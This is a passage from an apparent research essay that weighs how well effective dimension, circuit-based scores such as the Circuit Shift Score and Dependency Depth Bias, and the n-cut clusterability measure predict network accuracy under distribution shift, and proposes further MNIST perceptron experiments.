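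They also tested the idea on public networks trained on ImageNet. Each architecture came with an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy. A rule based on effective dimension and a related measure predicted which set would do better on a new dataset, and was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, over a slightly different set of comparisons. But the rule chose the older weights for all but one of the architectures in the published table, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). This test is therefore much weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 experiments.

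Chou and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted versions of the same images, with changes such as added noise, fog or altered contrast. The classes stayed the same, so they could measure accuracy directly. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, although it didn't always work, and the relationship with effective dimension did not hold. A measurement that predicts accuracy under one kind of shift may therefore be useless for another. The result on corrupted images is the most relevant one for MNIST, because noisy digits are much closer to these images than to new classes.

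### Scores based on circuits

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) predicts accuracy under shift from circuits inside vision transformers, which are image networks built like language models. A circuit here is a graph of the connections between a network's components, with each edge weighted by its effect on the output. One way to measure that effect is to replace the edge's signal with its average over the dataset. A circuit can change when the images change, unlike the graph behind the n-cut.

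One of their scores, the Circuit Shift Score, uses this property to monitor a network without labelled data. It compares the network's circuits on original and new images. One version measures what share of the important edges the two circuits don't have in common. Another compares the eigenvalues of the circuits' Laplacians:

$$d(C_1,C_2)=\sqrt{\sum_i\bigl(\lambda_i(C_1)-\lambda_i(C_2)\bigr)^2}.$$

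These eigenvalues are linked to the n-cut, so a change in the circuit's clustering could increase this distance, but so could many other changes. The score can also be compared across many sets of images for one network, whereas the n-cut could only help to compare different networks.

Peng and colleagues choose between networks using a score called Dependency Depth Bias (DDB). Its name suggests that it compares dependence on deeper and shallower layers. They tested it on microscope slides from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different locations, and PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. For PACS, they trained networks on one style and tested them on each of the other three, which gives 12 combinations. The table averages the correlations that the supplement to *Inside-Out* reports for these combinations.

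| Predictor of accuracy on the new style | Average $R^2$ | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DDB, "deep" version | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| DDB, "out" version | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Test accuracy on the original style | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Average confidence | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Sharpness | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Both DDB scores beat test accuracy on $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit explains. But to choose the best network, we only need to rank the networks, and the circuit scores are barely better than test accuracy at that. Sharpness is nearly useless, as it was for the BERT copies.

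These networks also varied widely in overall quality. Some started from random weights, while others had already trained on large image collections. Their average accuracy on the original PACS style ranged from 48% to 97%, depending on the starting point. In such a mixed set, almost any sign of overall quality would correlate with accuracy on new styles, so the high correlations are less impressive than they would be among networks with similar accuracy on the original style.

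They also concern accuracy under shift, not the ID–OOD gap. Networks that started from random weights had an average gap of 27.6 points on PACS, slightly less than the 28.9 points of networks first trained on the largest version of ImageNet. Yet their accuracy on new styles was 20%, compared with 68% for the pretrained networks, so choosing the group with the smaller gap would have meant choosing the much less accurate one.

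Circuit scores may also be hard to apply to small networks. Peng and colleagues compared six ways of finding circuits, measuring how closely each circuit's outputs matched those of the whole network. Two of the six did worse than choosing edges at random in a small transformer trained on coloured MNIST digits, but all six did better than random in a larger transformer trained on the same digits.

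### What the clusterability studies lack

The table compares these studies with the main n-cut experiments of Filan and colleagues on MNIST perceptrons.

| | Juneja and colleagues | Chou and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar networks compared | 48 or 100 per task | 48 per architecture and algorithm | Varied starting points and settings | 5 or 10 per training method |
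| Accuracy on ordinary data | Nearly equal | Training above 99%, test 88–95% | Very different | Nearly equal within a method |
| Shifted data | Specially built sentence pairs | New classes, corrupted images | New styles, hospitals and locations | None |
| Simpler predictors | Sharpness, distance between weights | Test accuracy and others | Test accuracy, confidence and others | None |

The main thing missing from the n-cut experiments is shifted data, but testing the existing perceptrons on noisy digits wouldn't be enough. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 with ten networks, or about 0.28 with 48.

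The networks also need to differ in the quantity being studied. Chou and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay, which changed the effective dimension while training accuracy stayed above 99%. To vary the n-cut, researchers could change the strength of Filan and colleagues' clustered initial weights, which hardly affected accuracy on clean digits.

Finally, the n-cut would have to predict something that simpler measurements don't. The obvious comparison is accuracy on clean test digits, since ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted photographs and ranked the PACS networks almost as well as the circuit scores did. Another is the total size of the weights, which regularisation changes along with the n-cut. If the n-cut still predicted accuracy on shifted digits among perceptrons matched on clean accuracy and total weight size, that would be good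 evidence that clusters matter, or at least that they are a useful warning sign.
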